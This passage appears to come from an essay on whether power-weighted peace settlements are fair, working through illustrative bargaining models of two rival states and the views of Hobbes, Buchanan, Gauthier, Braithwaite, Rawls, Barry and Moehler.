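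Taylor also finds that moderate uncertainty leads the government to offer the rebels more, to be sure of peace. When uncertainty is high, the government offers less and accepts a risk of war. A division that looks generous at signing may therefore reflect the government's fear of a shock more than the rebels' expected strength.

### Limiting arms

A cap on arms directly limits the waste. If the illustrative model uses full weighting but limits each side to 0.05 of arms, both buy up to the limit and each ends with 0.45, instead of the 0.25 it would have without a cap. The settlement must ignore arms above the limit, or a side could break the cap to claim a larger share.

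A lower cap would save more but make cheating more tempting. If each side may hold only 0.01, a side that secretly arms for an attack can expect 0.63, compared with 0.49 if it keeps to the agreement. The lowest cap that is safe without inspections is 0.05, because a secret attack then gains nothing.

Baliga and Sjöström describe a model by Debs and Monteiro (2014) in which a country can secretly invest in a weapon that will permanently shift the balance of power. Its rival sees only an imperfect sign of the investment and may attack on suspicion. Patient countries have the most to gain from a long peace, but they also gain more from a permanent advantage, while the cost of investing stays the same. Patience can therefore make an agreement harder to sustain.

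Even a cap that everyone obeys may not equalize power, because equal budgets can buy unequal forces. If technology makes each unit of A's arms as effective as four of B's, A wins 80 percent of the time at any equal cap. The parties would then have to give A a larger share or give B a higher limit. A would have little reason to accept a higher limit for B unless it was compensated for its lost advantage, and that compensation would again reward A for its technology.

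### Weighting only as far as deterrence requires

In the illustrative model, setting λ at 0.2 preserves peace with the least arming. Finding that value requires knowing how much of the prize a war would destroy. If war would leave 0.9 of the prize instead of 0.8, λ has to be 0.4, and a rule set at 0.2 would give both sides a reason to attack.

A shift in power can also raise the λ needed to prevent war. If A's arms become four times as effective and λ stays at 0.2, each side buys 0.032 of arms and the settlement gives A 0.56 of the prize. A would attack, because it could expect 0.64 from war with the arms it already has. λ would have to rise to about 0.49 to make it unprofitable for A to attack, either with those arms or by buying more. The two sides would then spend a total of about 0.16 on arms, up from 0.1 before the shift.

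If A expects the rule to adjust in this way, it has a reason to develop the technology. Its payoff after paying for arms would rise from 0.45 to about 0.57, so any research programme costing less than 0.12 would be worthwhile. Refusing to adjust the rule would remove that reward only if A could not take more by force. B has a reason to attack before the technology is ready if it expects to lose enough under the new terms.

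## Is a bargain weighted by power fair?

State A expects 0.7 from war and B expects 0.1, so a division of 0.8 and 0.2 would keep the peace, but an equal split would not. Someone who defends that division may mean that the parties will end up agreeing to it, that each would be wise to accept it, or that it is just. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true when another is false. A shopkeeper's payment of protection money to a gang is predictable and may be wise, but the gang's demand is still unjust. When the Center on Long-Term Risk describes compromises as necessarily weighted by power, it is making the first claim, about what parties will agree to.

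### Contracts that follow the balance of power

The tradition behind power-weighted bargains goes back to Thomas Hobbes. As Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains, Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that life without government would be a war of all against all, so everyone gains by obeying a government strong enough to prevent it. He also thought people were roughly equal, since even the weakest could kill the strongest.

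The economist James Buchanan dropped the assumption of equality in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, people without laws divide their efforts between producing goods, stealing them and guarding them, until nobody can do better by changing course alone. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution and treats it as the only possible starting point for bargaining. The first contract is a disarmament agreement, because everyone gains by spending less on theft and defence. If someone lives better by stealing than by working, the others must also pay that person to respect their property. If people are very unequal, the contract might even establish slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence.

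The terms also have to change as power changes. In an example from the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, anarchy would give one person 10 units and another 2, and a contract gives them 15 and 7. Later, the first person comes to believe that anarchy would now give each of them 6. Buchanan suggests that this person might agree to 13 and 9 to make the peace more secure.

The second person would still be worse off in anarchy, with 6 units, than under the old contract, with 7. The pressure for change comes from the new contract they might negotiate, which would now give each of them 11 if they divided the gains equally. Buchanan argues that as people's rights fall further behind what they could expect from renegotiation, fewer people respect the rules voluntarily. The state must then spend more on enforcement or revise the contract.

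This is a strong practical argument for letting a settlement follow power, but it concerns only what people will agree to and comply with. Buchanan avoids relying on justice, and says that treating the status quo as the starting point for reform does not mean defending it. He suggests that some rich heirs who call for redistribution in the name of justice may be protecting wealth they could not hold in a real struggle. If his account showed that the resulting terms were just, it would also show that some contracts of slavery were just.

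### Gauthier's limit on exploitation

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to derive morality from a bargain. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that people who care only about their own interests would have reason to accept moral constraints, and that these constraints would be impartial.

The first problem is explaining why such people would keep an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives an example in which two people get 2 each if both keep a promise and 1 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, that person gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each person does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so two people who always maximise their own payoff get 1 each. Gauthier recommends keeping the promise with anyone who is disposed to do the same. Two people with that disposition get 2 each if they can recognise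 it in each other.

The second problem is which agreement to make. Gauthier's bargaining rule selects the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible, where a party's concession is the share of its largest possible gain that it gives up. With two parties, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The result depends heavily on the starting point, and Lehning notes in *Right Constraints?* that any unfairness there is likely to carry through to the outcome.

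Gauthier therefore rejects both Buchanan's natural distribution and the threat point. He adopts the proviso, a condition based on an idea of John Locke's, which rules out making oneself better off by making others worse off. Suppose Alice can grow 12 units of food and Bob can grow 2. Bob does better by stealing 5 from Alice, who also spends 1 on guarding her crop and is left with 6. If they farmed together, they could produce 18.

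| Starting point | Alice's share of the 18 | Bob's share of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob steals (6 and 5) | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Nobody steals (12 and 2) | 14 | 4 |

The proviso removes Bob's reward for being a good thief, but it leaves him with 4 units when he could get 5 by stealing. By Gauthier's own account, people have reason to restrain themselves only if they do better than they would if nobody did. Bob does worse, so he has the same kind of reason to refuse as state A has to refuse an equal split. If working together added more than 6 units instead of 4, Bob would get more than 5 and would have reason to accept. The proviso can therefore keep the peace only when cooperation is productive enough that neither party would gain more from theft or conquest.

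The proviso also allows some bargains that look exploitative. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025) describes a doctor who has the only cure for a fatal illness and will give it to a patient who agrees to become the doctor's servant. The patient would have died without the doctor, so the offer makes nobody worse off. But it gives the doctor the kind of power over the patient that the article treats as objectionable.

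Critics of Gauthier make the more basic objection that his theory gives the powerless almost no protection. The proviso applies only between people who have something to gain by cooperating. Suppose working with Bob would bring Alice 2 extra units, but driving him away and taking his land would bring her 3. If Alice cared only about herself, the theory would give her no reason to bargain with him. The slug in Armstrong's story is in the same position, since it has nothing the republic wants. So are animals, future generations and people too disabled to return a favour. Their protection would depend on somebody powerful happening to care about them.

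Hobbes's argument for keeping promises doesn't help here. He warned that people who break their word will find no one willing to deal with them, but a strong party loses little if the only people who distrust it have nothing to offer. Gauthier could reply that self-interest can't justify any more morality than this, and that many people also care about others for their own sake. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of cooperation, but in making it he would concede that the theory leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by justice.

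### The pianist and the trumpeter

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite was the first to use bargaining theory to settle a question of fairness. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, considered two neighbours who disturb each other with their music: Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives their utilities:

| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
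|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

Playing at the same time is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays.

To get this result, he first chose a common unit of utility, which makes 1 unit on Luke's scale worth 5/6 of a unit on Matthew's. If each man cared only about finishing ahead of the other, both would play every evening and Matthew would finish 1/9 ahead. The recommended division is the efficient plan that preserves this lead, much as the CoCo value preserves the result of a contest. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, welcomed the use of mathematics in ethics but found the case for the common unit weak, because it rested mostly on geometry, which he doubted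 would persuade Luke and Matthew.

The symmetric Nash solution needs no common unit, but it gives Luke even fewer evenings. If a breakdown means that both men play, Luke gets only about 3 evenings out of 43. If it means silence, he gets about 13. Matthew still gets more than half in that case because Luke finds listening to the other man a better substitute for playing than Matthew does. But Luke loses the other 10 evenings only because the first case assumes that the men will drown each other out if they fail to agree. Matthew would not want to carry out that threat while Luke was playing, since he would get 2/9 by listening and only 1/9 by joining in.

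In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls makes the case more extreme. Suppose Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew then loses nothing when they play at the same time, so Luke has nothing to offer him. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to play as often as he liked.

Rawls concludes that bargaining theory can't explain fairness if it takes people's circumstances and preferences as given. It first needs a morally acceptable starting point. He proposes that people choose principles of justice without knowing their class, talents or strength. Someone who might turn out to be either the violinist or the drummer would have no reason to favour the drummer. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later book in which Rawls says that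 fair terms must "eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time.

Rawls also says that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He presents this as an assumption, and he admits elsewhere that definitions can't settle fundamental questions. But he defends it on the grounds that people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. A principle that awards the prize to whoever would win it by force defeats that purpose, even if it saves the parties from fighting.

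Defenders of power-weighted terms can answer that wages and prices also depend on bargaining strength, and that few people consider every such bargain unjust. But people usually make these bargains under laws that forbid violence and theft. Someone can accept unequal wages without accepting that a capacity for violence should affect a bargain's terms.

### Mutual advantage and impartiality

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry uses the quarrelling neighbours to introduce two ways of thinking about justice. The first, which he calls justice as mutual advantage, treats justice as limits on self-interest that benefit everyone. Hobbes and Gauthier belong to this tradition. The second, justice as impartiality, requires terms that people could defend without appealing to their own bargaining position.

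A bargain can pass the first test and fail the second. According to *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128*, an Il Sole 24 Ore column on Barry's work, Barry argued that an agreement can be stable and good for both sides but still unjust, because the weaker side may accept it only for lack of a better alternative. For example, B accepts 0.2 because B prefers it to war, and would have accepted 0.11 for the same reason.

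Impartial theories have their own problem, since they must explain why a strong party should comply with terms that require it to give something up. Barry later tried to make a case for liberal egalitarian principles that would be valid for everyone, but *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial* (2009) argues that he failed. Even if he had succeeded, A might fully understand the argument and still go to war.

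### A guaranteed minimum

In *Minimal Morality* (2018), Michael Moehler looks for a principle that could work between parties who share no moral views, have no arbitrator they both trust and are ready to fight. Messina and Wiens explain in *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (2020) that Moehler starts from the Nash solution but adds a minimum. Each party must be able to enter the process with enough to meet its basic needs, if the disputed goods allow it. The parties then divide the rest according to their bargaining power.

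Suppose B needs 0.25 to meet its basic needs. Moehler's principle raises B's fallback from 0.1 to 0.25 and leaves A's at 0.7. The remaining 0.05 is split equally, so A gets 0.725 and B gets 0.275, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 under the ordinary Nash solution. Both still prefer this to war. But if B needs 0.35, A can get at most 0.65 and would do better by fighting. The principle can secure a party's basic needs only if the other party still gets at least as much as it would from war, so it may not protect the parties who most need protection.

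Moehler defends the minimum on grounds of prudence. People who cannot meet their basic needs have a reason to take what they can by violence, so a settlement that leaves them destitute will not last. He also assumes that rational parties strongly prefer peace, on almost any terms. If A would fight over 0.05 of the prize, it doesn't fit that assumption well.

Moehler goes further and argues that his principle is the only one that rational parties in this situation would follow. Messina and Wiens tested this claim with a model in which two people, Rowan and Collins, face the same conflict repeatedly. Each follows a principle for dividing the prize. They divide it peacefully if their principles match and fight if they don't. Moehler compares his principle only with the two that give everything to one side, and in that comparison it does look like the only sensible choice.

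The result changes when the list includes fixed divisions, such as three eighths for Rowan and five eighths for Collins. If both expect to get more from this division than from fighting, neither gains by abandoning it alone. Suppose a division based on power would give Rowan three quarters. He would prefer that, but if he expects Collins to insist on five eighths, he still does better by accepting three eighths than by fighting. The same holds for infinitely many other divisions. A difference in power that both can see may help them settle on one of these divisions, but they can be rational without using that difference to choose.

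In this model, the parties can't make offers or bind themselves in advance. If they could, Rowan might hold out for more. But his success would depend on the bargaining procedure and on what Collins expected, so prudence alone would still not pick out Moehler's principle. Messina and Wiens also reject the weaker claim that prudence favours Moehler's principle over the ordinary Nash solution.

Their criticism applies to other arguments from prudence. A and B are each wise to refuse any deal that is worse for it than war, but how much more each should demand depends on what it expects the other to do.

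### When an equal deal would bring war

Power therefore limits which settlements can keep the peace, but it leaves a choice among them. An equal split will not keep the peace if A will fight over it, even if the split is just, but any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9 could. One can accept Buchanan's view of what people will agree to and Rawls's view of what is just, and choose the most equal division that A will accept.

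| What B does | A's payoff | B's payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on an equal split, so A attacks | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Accepts the symmetric Nash solution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gets the most equal peaceful division | just over 0.7 | just under 0.3 | about 0.4 |

So if B values equality, it should press for nearly 0.3, leaving a small margin in case it has underestimated A's war payoff, rather than insist on an equal split that A is sure to reject. War would leave B with less on average and would not make the two sides more equal. The gap of 0.6 is only an average, because after a war the winner would have the whole prize and the loser would have nothing.

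B can accept such terms without agreeing that they are just. *Wealth, Power, and Equality* argues that people can waive their claim not to be under another's power, but the waiver is valid only if they had decent alternatives. B's alternative is a war it will probably lose, so it keeps its complaint against A and its reason to seek better terms later. In the meantime, it can try to make war damaging enough to A that A will accept an equal split, for example by joining a defensive alliance.

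B may be right to refuse terms even if they look better than war. A concession now may encourage further demands, and weighting by power gives A a reason to arm. The terms may also be so degrading that B would rather fight, as it might if A offered Buchanan's contract of slavery. Counting only B's share of the territory then overstates what the settlement is worth to B.

If A is the party that values equality, it can accept 0.5 and there will be no war. B and an arbitrator have to take A's refusal of an equal split as given, but A decides whether to refuse. A may still have reasons to want more, such as the needs of its own people or a fear that B will use the territory against it. But A can't argue that an equal division is impossible because it would lead to war, since A would be the one to start that war.
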